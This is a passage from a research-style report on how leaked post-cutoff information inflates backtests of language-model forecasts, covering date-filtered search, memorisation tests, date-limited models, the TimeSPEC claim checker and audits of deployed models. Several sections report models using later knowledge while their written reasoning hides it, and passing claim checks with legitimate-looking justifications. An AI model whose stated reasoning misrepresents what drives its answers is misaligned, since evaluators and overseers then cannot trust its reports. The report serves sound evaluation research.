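Evaluators can guard against this by dating each finding from its first public trace. This means searching for earlier titles, the authors' talks, conference programmes, press reports and pilot results, and reading the registry's change log. The search is slow and still misses things, as Vivalt's late exclusions showed. Asking the authors when they first presented a result would probably catch some traces that a search misses.

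### Search results from the future

Vivalt switched off web search, so the models could not find the results that way. But a real forecaster would search for information, so testers who want to evaluate a whole forecasting system often allow searches limited to pages from before a certain date.

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested how well date filters work on Google and DuckDuckGo. They took 393 questions with known answers from the forecasting platform Metaculus and searched for pages from before each question opened. A language model graded about 100 pages per question for later information, and a third of the pages contained some. For 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page revealed the answer. The model's grades matched human annotators' grades for 76% of a sample of 134 pages,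 so the exact shares are uncertain, but such leaks are clearly common.

Many of these pages had changed since they first appeared. A search limited to pages from before November 2021 returned a missile database from 2017 that listed launches up to 2023. An article from 2016 had a sidebar with news of a launch in December 2023. Another page gave its last update as 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. One search returned a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran that ran to 2025, and the absence of a war from it answered the question of whether there would be one by 2024.

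Pages were less likely to contain information from after the date limit when the limit was more recent, presumably because they had had less time to change. The share that did was about 46% for questions from 2021 and 27% for those from 2025.

Even a search that returned only old, unchanged pages could leak later information, because search engines rank old pages using what became important later. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018 and got prominent results about the city's Institute of Virology, which became widely known only during the COVID-19 pandemic. In a backtest on research, an obscure pilot study might rank first because a well-known later paper cites it.

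Some testers have a language model discard pages that contain later information, but this can introduce another bias. If an article originally contained evidence against the eventual outcome and its publisher later updated it, discarding it also removes evidence that would have misled a real forecaster. A better method is to save copies of pages before the results exist and search only those, using plain keyword matching or a ranking model from the same period. One benchmark uses saved pages but still ranks them with live Google results, so some bias may remain. El Lahib and colleagues recommend saved copies but did not test how much they help.

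### Questions chosen after the answer is known

A backtest can include only questions whose answers are already known, and this alone may reveal the answer. If a tester in 2025 includes a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, the answer must be no, because a yes could not be confirmed until 2026, when she would have turned 100.

Paleka and colleagues looked for this and related problems in four forecasting datasets. At least 3.8% of the questions in a dataset by Halawi and colleagues and at least 10% in one by Tao and colleagues had an early answer of this kind. The other two datasets, by Dai and colleagues and by an earlier team that included Paleka, contain questions that language models wrote from news articles. Many ask about details that nobody would have thought of beforehand, such as whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in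 Detroit. By a rough, subjective estimate, such questions make up over 90% of Dai's dataset, but there is no figure for the earlier team's.

They also trained a small language model from 2021 on Dai's multiple-choice questions, without giving it any news. It chose the correct answer from four options up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so the wording must have revealed many of the answers. With a newer model and better instructions for writing the questions, accuracy was still 55%.

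Knowing that a result exists can help a model guess what it is. Suppose a drug trial is due to end in 2029, and in 2026 a tester asks a model to predict its result as part of a backtest. A backtest needs a known result, so the model can infer that the trial stopped early, probably because the drug worked unusually well, did harm or had no realistic chance of working. Similarly, if disappointing findings take longer to be published, a forecaster who knows that a result is available should expect a larger effect than they would from the study plan alone.

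Paleka and colleagues recommend using a question only if the tester could have confirmed every possible answer by the time of the test. To apply this to studies, a tester would have to choose them by their planned end dates and then track down the missing results, which takes far more work than collecting published papers.

### Asking a model what it remembers

Testers often check for leakage by asking a model to recall the result. To interpret the answer, they need to know how often a model that hadn't seen the result would get it right. Arunkumar and colleagues gave language models the date of a quarter between 2000 and 2024 and asked whether US economic growth had been above or below 2%. They scored the answers by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen high-growth quarter than to a randomly chosen low-growth one. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5.

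One of the models was a version of ChronoGPT trained only on text from before 2012. Its AUC was 0.64 overall and still 0.60 on the quarters from 2012 onwards, which its training data could not have covered. It had apparently learned associations between dates and growth that happened to carry over. An AUC above 0.5 is therefore not enough to show that a model has memorized outcomes. Six of seven modern models did significantly better than a fairer benchmark, a series of ChronoGPT versions that each answered only about periods after its own training data. Those six have probably memorized which years had strong growth.

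Other checks score how predictable a text's wording is to the model and use that score to estimate whether the text was in the training data. Arunkumar and colleagues found that these scores mostly reflected a document's age and type. Among documents of the same type and year, the scores did not distinguish those in OLMo 2's training data from the rest. The compression test that Luo and colleagues ran on neuroscience abstracts works on a similar principle and had a similar weakness.

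The same logic applies to backtests on research. If a new model predicts a study well, testers should compare its results with those of a model that cannot have seen the study, using the same questions. GPT-5.1 has roughly this role in Vivalt's test.

### Removing names and telling the model to forget

A tester can also delete names, places and dates so that a model is less likely to recognise a study. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) describes earlier finance research in which this reduced leakage, but warns that the deletions may also remove meaning. Arunkumar and colleagues cite a test by Glasserman and Lin in which a GPT model traded more profitably on headlines without company names, even for a period its training data covered. The names seem to have distracted the model more than its memory of later events helped it.

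Research plans are hard to disguise. The discount experiment, for example, would be recognisable from its 13 groups and its thresholds even without the shop's name, and deleting those details would remove information needed to forecast the result.

A much easier method is to tell the model to ignore what it learned after a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this with nine models and 477 Metaculus questions. About 200 of the questions had been settled before any of the models' cutoffs, and the rest after all of them. The models forecast the older questions much better. An instruction to use only knowledge from before January 2023 closed 48% of the gap in Brier scores. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics, perhaps because major political events appear so often in the training data.

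Inspecting the models' reasoning did not reveal the problem. With the instruction, over 98% of the reasoning texts did not mention later events, yet the forecasts were still better for the older questions. The remaining gaps were larger for the three models specially trained in reasoning than for the other six.

Leakage may not account for all of the 52%. Even a model that followed the instruction perfectly should do worse on the newer questions, because it would be forecasting at least two years ahead, compared with at most about 15 months for the older ones. Comparing two models on the same questions gives more convincing evidence. On questions from late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data cover most or all of that period, had a Brier score of 0.136, while GPT-5.1, with a September 2024 cutoff, scored 0.204. On questions that neither could have seen, GPT-5.1 was slightly better. This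 is only one pair of models, but the difficulty of the questions can't easily explain the result.

### A survey that some models could have seen

Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, used an instruction of this kind and then altered the prompts to look for signs of memory. A survey in 2021 and 2022 had asked people in 125 countries how many of their compatriots would give 1% of their income to fight climate change, and four models estimated the answer for each country. Worldwide, 69% of people were willing to contribute, but people believed that only 43% were. The best model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was off by about 5 percentage points on average when the prompt described the country and gave the share of its people who were actually willing.

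The survey's results came out in a paper in February 2024 and on a website that April. The reported cutoffs are October 2023 for GPT-4o mini, July 2024 for Claude, August 2024 for Llama 4 Maverick and January 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three of the four models could therefore have seen the results. (In their discussion, Powdthavee and Geiger also count GPT-4o mini among the models trained after the release, which contradicts the cutoff they list.)

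Powdthavee and Geiger reasoned that a model with memorised national figures would base its answers on the country's name, while one that worked from the prompt would base them on the data provided. Swapping names between rich and poor countries changed the average error by less than 1 point for every model. They also replaced the willingness figures with false ones, so that a country where most people were willing appeared to have only 15% willing. This raised the error by 5.3 points for GPT-4o mini, 3.8 for Gemini and 1.6 for Llama. Powdthavee and Geiger conclude that the models mainly inferred their answers from the prompt, but acknowledge they cannot fully rule out recall.

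Claude fits this conclusion least well. False willingness figures raised its error by only 0.8 points, which may be due to chance. If Claude had depended on those figures, its forecasts should have been badly wrong, so it must have drawn on something else, either general knowledge about each country or the survey itself. Its average error was only 7.6 points when it was given just the country's name.

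The tests could also miss a vaguer kind of memory. A model that had read only the two worldwide averages could subtract 26 points from each country's willingness. Its predictions would not depend on country names and would change when it was given false figures, just like those of a model that had never seen the survey and reasoned from the data. Powdthavee and Geiger point out that the national gaps appeared only in a figure and on an interactive website, so a model is unlikely to have learned them from text, but a single sentence could convey the worldwide averages. Separating these explanations would require a survey whose results came out after all four cutoffs.

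### Checking the date of every claim

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, proposed TimeSPEC, a system that checks whether a model's reasons for a forecast rely on information from after a reference date. The model searches for pages from before that date and drafts a forecast with reasons. The system splits the reasons into separate claims and looks up when each became public. If any claim is too recent, the model searches again and writes new reasons, which go through the same check. The final forecast may use only the question and the claims that passed.

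To measure leakage, Zhang and colleagues estimate how much each claim influences the forecast. They use the Shapley value, which is the average change in the forecast from adding a claim, over every possible order of adding the claims. The leaked share is the fraction of total influence that comes from claims that are too recent. If three claims have influences of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and only the first is too recent, the leaked share is 0.3/0.5 = 60%.

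They tested three models on 1,942 questions settled before the models' cutoffs and 827 settled afterwards. These are the leaked shares:

| Method | Older questions: Qwen3.5 / Kimi K2.5 / Claude Sonnet 4 | Newer questions: same models |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to respect the date | 5.2% / 2.7% / 1.0% | 0.6% / 0.5% / 0.2% |
| Instruction plus self-review | 1.6% / 1.7% / 0.8% | 0.5% / 0.4% / 0.2% |
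| Date-limited search | 13.1% / 8.9% / 4.7% | 16.7% / 17.0% / 18.5% |
| TimeSPEC | 1.8% / 1.0% / 0.8% | 3.7% / 2.7% / 4.2% |

The models could not have memorised the answers to the newer questions, so the high shares for date-limited search must come from pages that the date filter let through. TimeSPEC removed more than three-quarters of this leakage, so it is a useful defence for a test that allows search.

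Checking the written claims is a weaker defence against memory, because the measure covers only what the model writes down. Li and colleagues found that a forecast can benefit from later knowledge even when the reasoning shows no sign of it. The same model also writes TimeSPEC's final forecast, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the leaked information remains in its memory. If a model remembers that a new tutoring programme worked, it could justify a correct forecast entirely with older studies in which tutoring worked, and every claim would pass the check.

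The effect on accuracy depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3.5 rank shares by their returns from December 2019 to June 2020, when the pandemic hit the markets. It scored 0.704 with a simple instruction and 0.613 with TimeSPEC, while a random ranking would average 0.5. They regard the lower score as what an honest analyst could have achieved in December 2019. It may still be too high, since 12% of the influence came from claims that were too recent. For 100 US Supreme Court cases, where earlier rulings provide legitimate evidence, the two methods scored almost the same (0.815 and 0.818).

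### Models trained only on old text

A model trained only on earlier text has no later results to ignore. For *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models from scratch, with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. They sorted web pages by the date a program copied them, which is safer than using the publication date because a copy made in 2015 can't contain text added in 2016. The examples that teach a model to follow instructions are harder to date, since today's examples come from people and models with current knowledge. The researchers therefore had a current model turn old pages into questions and answers, and kept only those made up of words from the page and a fixed list of connecting words.

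Older documents are harder to clean. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained a model on English text from before 1931 and filtered out documents with anachronisms. The model still named Franklin D. Roosevelt as the president in 1936 and gave some information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such leaks can come from misdated documents or from introductions and footnotes added later to old books.

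The larger problem for backtests is that date-limited models are weak. The biggest model in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Kelly, Schwab and colleagues, 2026) has 4 billion parameters and averaged 58.1% on seven tests of common-sense reasoning. ChronoGPT averaged 48.9%, and Google's Gemma 3 4B, which is about the same size as Kelly's model but has no date limit, averaged 69.2%. Kelly and colleagues argue that avoiding later text reduces performance very little and that the remaining gap is mostly due to scale. But 11 points is a substantial gap between models of similar size, and both are far less capable than the models Vivalt tested.

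These models would greatly ease the shortage of studies, because one with a 2016 cutoff could be tested on any experiment first made public since then. But Yan et al. and Kelly et al. tested theirs on stock returns, and predicting experiments may take more ability than such small models have. Even GPT-3.5 had almost no success in the test by Lippert et al., where GPT-4 did well. If a small date-limited model did badly, it would be unclear whether stronger models do well because of leakage or because they are better forecasters.

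*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) recommends comparing date-limited models with unrestricted ones of similar size. These models also differ in training data and methods, so a performance gap between them may not be due to leakage. Comparing versions of the same model with different cutoffs is cleaner. Arunkumar and colleagues did this for economic growth, but had too few quarters of data to tell whether the small models had memorized anything. Collections of research findings such as EconCausal are much larger, and dating each finding by its first public trace would allow a far more precise comparison.

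## How much leakage inflates a backtest score

A tester who finds a leak still doesn't know how much of the score to discount. A model may barely use a result it saw in training, or most of its apparent skill may come from vague traces of what happened. Zhang and Stadie set out to measure the inflation, the amount by which leakage improves a model's score. They worked out what a tester needs to measure it, tried their methods on a model in which they had planted leaks, and then audited models that people use.

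### The usual check and why it fails

Testers usually compare a model's score on questions that resolved before its training cutoff with its score on later questions. They suspect leakage if the model does better on the older questions, and conclude that the backtest is free of leakage if it does equally well on both. But a model that has memorised none of the answers may also do worse on later questions, because its knowledge goes out of date.

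Zhang and Stadie ran this check on questions where leakage was impossible if the documented cutoffs are right. They used yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark that draws on prediction markets and platforms such as Metaculus. For each of five leading models, they kept only questions that resolved at least 30 days after the model's cutoff. They then split these questions at the median resolution date and compared the two halves as if the split were the cutoff. Their score measures how much a model improves on the crowd's forecast:

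s = (c − Y)² − (P − Y)²

Here c is the crowd's probability, P is the model's, and Y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If c is 0.6, P is 0.8 and the event happens, the score is 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12.

Four of the five models scored significantly higher on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. A tester using the usual check would have concluded that outcomes from after the training cutoff had leaked into all four. The fifth, MiniMax-M3, had a gap of only 0.017, but it had the latest cutoff and so the shortest test period. When Zhang and Stadie limited all five models to that period, from March to July 2026, the gaps were all between 0.001 and 0.017. The gap for GPT-5.5 fell from 0.061 to 0.008.

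Zhang and Stadie attribute the original gaps to recency. The mix of questions may also have changed over the longer periods, for example if the crowd was easier to beat on the earlier questions. Their data don't fully separate these explanations, but either one would make the check unreliable.

### What scores alone cannot determine

Suppose a model has a Brier score of 0.12 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.18 on later ones. These two scores aren't enough to calculate how much leakage inflated the first. A tester would also need the score the model would have had on the older questions using only legitimate information. If that score is 0.12, the model knew more about the earlier period and there is no inflation. If it is 0.18, the inflation is 0.06. If the older questions were harder, it could be 0.22, and the inflation would be 0.10.

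Zhang and Stadie prove this in general. Let G be the time from the cutoff to a question's resolution, so that G is negative for older questions. Let m be the model's average loss on questions of a given difficulty and date, and m₀ the loss it would have had without leakage. The inflation is

B = E[m₀ − m | G < 0],

where E[… | G < 0] means the average over the older questions. The theorem assumes only that leakage doesn't make the model's scores worse on average and that it can't affect questions that resolve after the cutoff. Under these assumptions, the forecasts and outcomes are compatible with every value in the range

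0 ≤ B ≤ E[1 − m | G < 0].

In the example, B could be anywhere from 0 to 0.88. The upper end is absurd, because the honest model would have to be certain and wrong every time. A tester might reasonably assume that the honest model would do at least as well as always answering 50%, which has a Brier score of 0.25. This narrows the range to between 0 and 0.13, but the observed gap of 0.06 could still be entirely leakage or entirely recency. More questions would make the estimate of m more precise but wouldn't narrow the range any further.

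The theorem also means that equal scores before and after the cutoff don't prove that a backtest is free of leakage, since leakage may have offset the difficulty of harder questions in the older group. The same applies to the comparison of GPT-4's correlations on published and unpublished survey experiments.

### Memorised figures and small samples

*The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) proves that once a model has trained on an outcome, a correct forecast of it may come from skill or from memory, and no instruction to ignore later information can reveal which.

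GPT-4o had memorised a great deal of economic data. When asked for the US unemployment rate in a given month, it had an average error of 0.03 percentage points for months before its training cutoff of October 2023 and 0.26 points for months afterwards. Its average error on the closing level of the S&P 500 share index rose from 0.6% before the cutoff to 16.9% after it.

They also told GPT-4o to use nothing from after 2010 and asked whether economic growth had exceeded 2.5% in various quarters. When the restriction appeared only in the model's standing instructions, its accuracy was 97.6% for quarters up to 2010 and 98.0% for later ones. When they repeated the restriction in each question, the model declined to answer for 38 of the 51 later quarters and got nine of the other 13 right. It may still have been able to recall the figures for the quarters it declined to answer.

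Some researchers test a model mainly on older questions and use a few post-cutoff ones as a robustness check. Lopez-Lira and colleagues warn that such a check is unlikely to detect memorisation. If a model answers 80% of 1,000 older questions correctly and 70% of 50 newer ones, the difference has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000 + 0.7 × 0.3/50) = 0.066, or 6.6 percentage points, so the 10-point drop could easily be due to chance. Lopez-Lira and colleagues recommend making the post-cutoff questions the main analysis if there are enough of them to be informative, as Vivalt did with economics studies.

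Research findings are probably harder to memorise than the figures in these tests. GPT-4o recalled share prices much less accurately for obscure companies. Its average error on month-end prices from 2014 to 2023 was about 3% for companies in the largest size group and 15% for those in the smallest. Far fewer web pages mention the treatment effect in a typical working paper than Apple's share price, so a model is less likely to reproduce the exact effect, though it may still have memorised that the programme being studied worked.

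### When rewriting a question hides the pattern

How testers write the questions also affects whether scores fall after the cutoff. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 1,643 questions from mathematics and physics papers released between May 2023 and June 2025. Each question had a single correct answer and required more than five steps of reasoning. Across eight models, accuracy was on average 2.2 percentage points higher on questions from papers released after the cutoff than on those from earlier papers.

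They then made fill-in-the-blank questions from the abstracts of 400 of the same papers and tested three of the models. This time accuracy mostly fell after the cutoff, by 0.7 to 2.3 points when a language model graded the answers. It fell more, by 3.5 to 5.3 points, on similar questions from an earlier collection of mathematics papers. Rewriting can also remove a decline. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did worse on programming problems published after their cutoffs, but this pattern largely disappeared when a language model reworded the problems without changing their solutions.

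Zhang, Dev and colleagues used OLMo 2, whose training data are public, to test whether the models were drawing on the papers. They chose 40 papers from those data and estimated how strongly each of 10,000 training documents had influenced the model's answers. The source paper had the most influence for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of the rewritten ones. The model had trained on all 40 papers, so the difference came from the questions.

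Remembering a phrase helps a model answer a fill-in-the-blank question but is of little help with a calculation that takes more than five steps. The lack of a decline may therefore mean that the models had seen the papers but gained little from them. Rewriting probably protects a backtest on treatment effects less well, because a model that vaguely remembers that a tutoring programme raised test scores can use that memory however the tester words the question.

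### How far a partial memory goes

Zhang and Stadie use a simple model to calculate what such a vague memory is worth. Let P₀ be the honest forecast and let leakage move it a share w of the way towards the outcome Y:

P = (1 − w)P₀ + wY.

Subtracting Y from both sides gives P − Y = (1 − w)(P₀ − Y), so leakage multiplies the error by 1 − w. If b₀ = (P₀ − Y)² is the honest squared error, the squared error with leakage is (1 − w)²b₀. The saving is

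b₀ − (1 − w)²b₀ = b₀w(2 − w).

Zhang and Stadie derived this for yes-or-no outcomes. The second column below extends the same algebra to an effect size, which works because MSE also squares the error:

| | Probability of an event | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Honest forecast | 0.30 | 0.30 SD |
| Forecast with leakage | 0.65 | 0.20 SD |
| Outcome | 1 | 0.10 SD |
| Share of the way moved, w | 0.5 | 0.5 |
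| Honest squared error, b₀ | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| Squared error with leakage | 0.1225 | 0.01 |
| Saving, b₀w(2 − w) | 0.3675 | 0.03 |

Moving a forecast halfway to the outcome removes 75% of its squared error, and moving it 30% of the way removes 51%. Slight leakage of the result can therefore improve a score substantially, even if the model could never reproduce the published number.

In Vivalt's May window, GPT-6 Astra's MSE was 39% lower than the MSE from predicting the mean of the other papers. By the same arithmetic, a forecaster with no more skill than that benchmark could match Astra if leakage moved every forecast 22% of the way to the result, since 0.22 × 1.78 = 0.39. Searching for near-perfect predictions would not catch this leakage. However, leaks would have to affect nearly every paper to have this effect.

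Leakage barely improves the score on results the model would have predicted well anyway. If a model without leakage gives an event a 95% chance and it happens, knowing the outcome would have improved the Brier score for that forecast by only 0.0025. Most of the inflation comes from surprising outcomes, so the share of results that leaked is a poor guide to how much the score is inflated. Leaking a tenth of the results has almost no effect on the score if those results were easy to predict.

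When a model predicts effect sizes, leakage can also help it predict the sampling error in a published estimate, which no forecaster could do without leakage. If the estimate has a standard error of 0.1 SD, even someone who knows the true effect has an expected squared error of 0.01. A model that has seen the estimate can do better, so an MSE clearly below the average squared standard error of the studies would be a strong sign of leakage.

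The formula assumes that leaked information helps a model predict the outcome, but early reports of research are sometimes misleading. If a seminar abstract describes a large effect that disappears in the final analysis, a model trained on the abstract may do worse than one that wasn't.

### Two ways to measure inflation

A tester can estimate the inflation with a regression discontinuity, which here means looking for a sudden drop in accuracy at the cutoff. A model's legitimate knowledge should go out of date gradually, but its memory of outcomes should stop abruptly where the training data end. Suppose a model's Brier score drifts from 0.14 to 0.15 as questions approach the cutoff, is 0.19 immediately after it, and then drifts upwards again. The jump of 0.04 estimates the inflation on questions just before the cutoff.

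The estimate is right only if the tester has the right cutoff and nothing else, such as the difficulty of the questions, changes abruptly at that date. The jump can also understate leakage. When the developer collects the data, few people have written about events from the last days before the cutoff, so a model may remember them less well than older ones. Other events, such as the outcome of a one-sided election, are practically certain before they officially happen, so a model can legitimately predict them even when they happen after its cutoff. A small jump therefore doesn't rule out serious leakage on questions from a year earlier.

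To correct the score on all older questions, a tester would have to extend the post-cutoff trend back to the period before the cutoff. Zhang and Stadie tried this for one version of GPT-4o on a coding benchmark. The correction ranged from −0.105 to +0.172 depending on the curve and the period they used, so it is too unstable to use.

The alternative is to compare the model with a clean control, a second model whose training data end before any of the questions resolve. Suppose the tested model's Brier score worsens by 0.06, from 0.12 on older questions to 0.18 on newer ones, and the control's worsens by 0.03, from 0.17 to 0.20. Leakage can't explain the control's change, so the estimated inflation is 0.06 − 0.03 = 0.03, and the tested model's corrected score on the older questions is 0.12 + 0.03 = 0.15. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

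The control can be less accurate overall, but the comparison works only if the two models' scores would worsen by the same amount without leakage. This is hard to satisfy because the control has an older cutoff and therefore less recent knowledge throughout the test. If the control is too weak to benefit from recent information, its score will hardly change, and the tester will mistake the other model's benefit from recent knowledge for leakage. If the control's score worsens too much for other reasons, it can hide real leakage.

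Other methods can detect leakage without measuring it. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) tests statistically whether a model's apparent accuracy depends on what it has memorised. Zhang and Stadie also tried asking each question in several wordings and checking the errors for a pattern that would indicate leakage. On real models, the result changed with the method they used to correct for overconfidence, so they don't rely on this test.

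### A model with planted leaks

To check their methods against a known answer, Zhang and Stadie further trained two copies of the open model Qwen3.5-35B on the same 95 million tokens (words or parts of words) of ordinary text. They mixed in invented news articles and similar documents about 988 forecasting questions. One copy's documents stated the real outcomes. The other copy was trained on the same documents with the outcomes removed, so it gained recent background knowledge without the answers. A separate language model checked that the first set of documents revealed the answers and the second did not.

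For each question, the models received 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 copies of the relevant documents, chosen at random. The inflation was the difference between the two models' Brier scores. It was −0.003, or practically zero, with no copies, about 0.01 with one, about 0.04 with 16, and 0.063 with 64. A single copy was enough to have an effect, and 64 copies had about six times the effect of one.

Inflation was also much larger on difficult questions, as the formula implies. With 64 documents, it was 0.010 on the fifth of questions where the copy without the answers had the smallest errors and 0.128 on the fifth where it had the largest. But when Zhang and Stadie used the same w for all questions, the formula overstated the inflation on the hardest ones. The leak moved those forecasts only about 16% of the way to the outcome, compared with about half on the easier questions. The model seems to absorb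 less of a leak when the result is surprising, even though those forecasts have the most room to improve.

The experiment also showed that the jump test can overstate inflation. The jump at the artificial cutoff was 0.052 for the copy with the answers and an insignificant 0.012 for the copy without them. The test had detected the leak, but the true average inflation across the 988 questions was only 0.024. About 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", which made the model more inclined to answer "no". This did little harm on the older questions, where "no" was usually right, but it made the model worse on the later ones, where 36% of the answers were "yes". The jump therefore reflected both better forecasts on the older questions and worse forecasts on the later ones. Zhang and Stadie estimated how much each contributed, but neither part was statistically significant by itself.

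The planted documents were added in a short burst of extra training, which may have a different effect from scattering the same facts through the original training data. Zhang and Stadie provide evidence on scattered facts by reanalysing Hubble, a set of models whose developers had put benchmark questions and answers into the original training data. One copy of a question raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point, 16 copies by 21 points and 256 copies by 40. The questions were ordinary ones with no dates, so the result confirms that repeated exposure inflates scores but is not evidence about recency.

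### Audits of deployed models

Zhang and Stadie next applied both methods to current models. In the jump tests, they compared each model with MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7 to remove changes that affected all models. In the comparisons with a clean control, they used GPT-5 and divided the questions at July 2025. None of these results was significantly positive. The last column gives the smallest inflation that each test would have had an 80% chance of detecting:

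| Model | Method | Estimated inflation | Smallest detectable |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Jump at cutoff | −0.009 | 0.077 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Jump at cutoff | +0.022 | 0.111 |
| GPT-5.4 | Jump at cutoff | −0.051 | 0.098 |
| GPT-5.5 | Jump at cutoff | +0.034 | 0.053 |
| Qwen3.5 | Clean control | +0.020 | 0.098 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Clean control | −0.016 | 0.047 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Clean control | −0.034 | 0.062 |
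| GLM-4.7 | Clean control | −0.031 | 0.052 |
| MiniMax-M3 | Clean control | 0.000 | 0.046 |

These tests could easily have missed leakage on the scale of the planted documents, which inflated scores by 0.024 on average. The negative estimates for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 are statistically significant, which suggests that GPT-5 was an imperfect control. When Zhang and Stadie replaced GPT-5 with the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, the estimate for Qwen3.5 rose from 0.020 to 0.055, though it was still not significant.

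The test of Qwen3.5 is also limited because the model's developer gives the training cutoff only as 2026, so questions from both before and after July 2025 may have been in the training data. If leakage inflated both groups' scores equally, comparing them would not reveal it.

Zhang and Stadie found a clear signal of leakage for GPT-5.5 when they compared its backtest with live forecasts from ForecastBench instead of another model's backtest. The live forecasts, which include some by GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5.1, can't contain leakage, so they are a cleaner reference. GPT-5.5's score relative to them was 0.078 higher on questions from the 90 days before its December 2025 cutoff than on questions from the 90 days after it (95% confidence interval: 0.057 to 0.124).

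This is a large effect, since always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25. Zhang and Stadie also found jumps with other time windows, 0.087 for 60 days and 0.061 for 120. But only 60 questions were on the earlier side. The method also produced some significant jumps at dates with no cutoff, although the largest was 0.048. The smaller estimate for GPT-5.5 in the table may be due to its comparison models, which had cutoffs in January 2026 and could have memorised the same events. Leakage is the most likely explanation for the jump, but the size of its effect is uncertain, and the planted-leak experiment suggests that a jump can overstate how much the older scores gained.

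As a further check, Zhang and Stadie ran the jump test on LiveCodeBench, a set of 1,055 programming problems dated by the contest in which they first appeared. Earlier research had documented contamination in this set. GPT-4o's first-attempt solve rate fell 9 percentage points more than the comparison models' did at its October 2023 cutoff, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell 9.5 points more at its April 2024 cutoff. Neither model had a significant jump at the other dates tested, which is good evidence that the method can locate real leakage.

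The test worked less well on newer models. GPT-5 had a significant jump of 11.9 points in the wrong direction at its cutoff, apparently because the comparison models improved more than GPT-5 on the later problems. Such a difference can just as easily hide leakage or create a false signal, so a tester needs to check that the models follow similar trends on questions new to both.

### Applying the methods to research results

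The audits used questions about public events and reported their results in Brier points, so the 0.078 can't be subtracted from a score based on treatment effects. The arithmetic of partial leakage applies to any squared error, but the share w would have to be estimated again for research findings, which appear in fewer documents than news events and often come with several competing numbers.

The signal for GPT-5.5 also doesn't discredit its forecasts in Vivalt's test. A jump at the cutoff is evidence that leakage inflated scores on older questions, but Vivalt used results first released from January 2026 onwards. The audit also offers some support for the reported cutoff, because accuracy should have dropped later if the training data had continued well into 2026. When Zhang and Stadie moved the assumed cutoff 30 and 60 days later, the jump shrank to 0.037 and 0.005, almost exactly as expected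 if the real cutoff was at the start of December.

The signal makes it more important to date each finding from its first public trace. The jump test can't correct a wrong date, because it relies on the same dates.

A jump test on research findings would need a large collection with carefully checked dates. Vivalt's sample grew by about four papers a month, which would give roughly a dozen papers in the 90 days on each side of a cutoff. By comparison, the GPT-5.5 signal came from 399 questions. Findings also often become public in stages, which would turn a sharp drop into a gradual decline that looks like an effect of recency.

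Comparing two models would be easier. A tester could give GPT-5.1 and GPT-6 Astra the plans of studies released between October 2024 and April 2026, which are new to GPT-5.1 but may be in Astra's training data. The tester would then do the same with studies released from May 2026 onwards, which should be new to both. If Astra's lead is much larger on the first group, either leakage or more recent general knowledge could explain it. A control model of similar ability with a cutoff shortly before October 2024 would give a clearer answer.

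Neither method can detect clues in the questions. If the wording of a choice question gives away the true finding, it helps a model on studies from both before and after the cutoff, so the score doesn't jump at the cutoff, and the comparison with a control may cancel out the effect. Testers can look for such clues by showing a model the answer options without describing the study and checking whether it still picks the true finding more often than a simple rule, such as always choosing the positive result.

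## What a newly published estimate can settle

Even without leakage, a backtest scores forecasts against published estimates, which can be wrong. Each estimate contains sampling noise, describes one place and time, and is published only if its authors decide to report it. A model can therefore predict published estimates well and still be a poor guide to policy.

### The published number, the true effect and the policy claim

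A forecast can concern the number that a paper will report, the true effect in the setting that the paper studied, or a general claim about a policy. Take the dispute over whether raising the minimum wage costs jobs. Suppose a state where few people earn the minimum raises it by 10%, and a model predicts that employment among low-paid workers will rise by 0.4%. In this invented example, only the first row is something that a tester could observe:

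| Quantity | Change in employment | Model's error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Published estimate for the state | +0.5% | 0.1 |
| True effect in the state | −0.3% | 0.7 |
| Average true effect of a 10% rise across all states | −2.0% | 2.4 |

A backtest would count this as an excellent forecast. But the published estimate was too high by chance, and the state was unusual because the minimum wage affected few of its workers. Anyone who took the model's success as evidence that minimum wages don't reduce employment would be wrong.

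Results often differ between settings. When Lee and colleagues paired comparable findings from different papers for EconCausal, 124 of the 415 pairs had different labels, and in 50 pairs one study reported a positive effect and the other a negative one. They found the pairs through citations and a language model's judgement of what was comparable, so these shares don't describe economics as a whole, and chance may explain some of the reversals. In Vivalt's collection of older development trials, predicting each trial's estimate from the average of the other trials of the same programme gave a median error of 0.093 SD and a mean error of 0.170 SD.

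A bigger study doesn't solve this problem. If true effects vary between settings with a standard deviation of τ, and a study has a standard error of s, its estimate typically differs from the average effect across settings by √(τ² + s²). With τ = 0.1 SD and s = 0.05 SD, this is 0.112 SD. Quadrupling the number of participants halves s but reduces the typical difference only to 0.103 SD. Testing whether a model is right about the general claim would take many studies of the same policy in different places.

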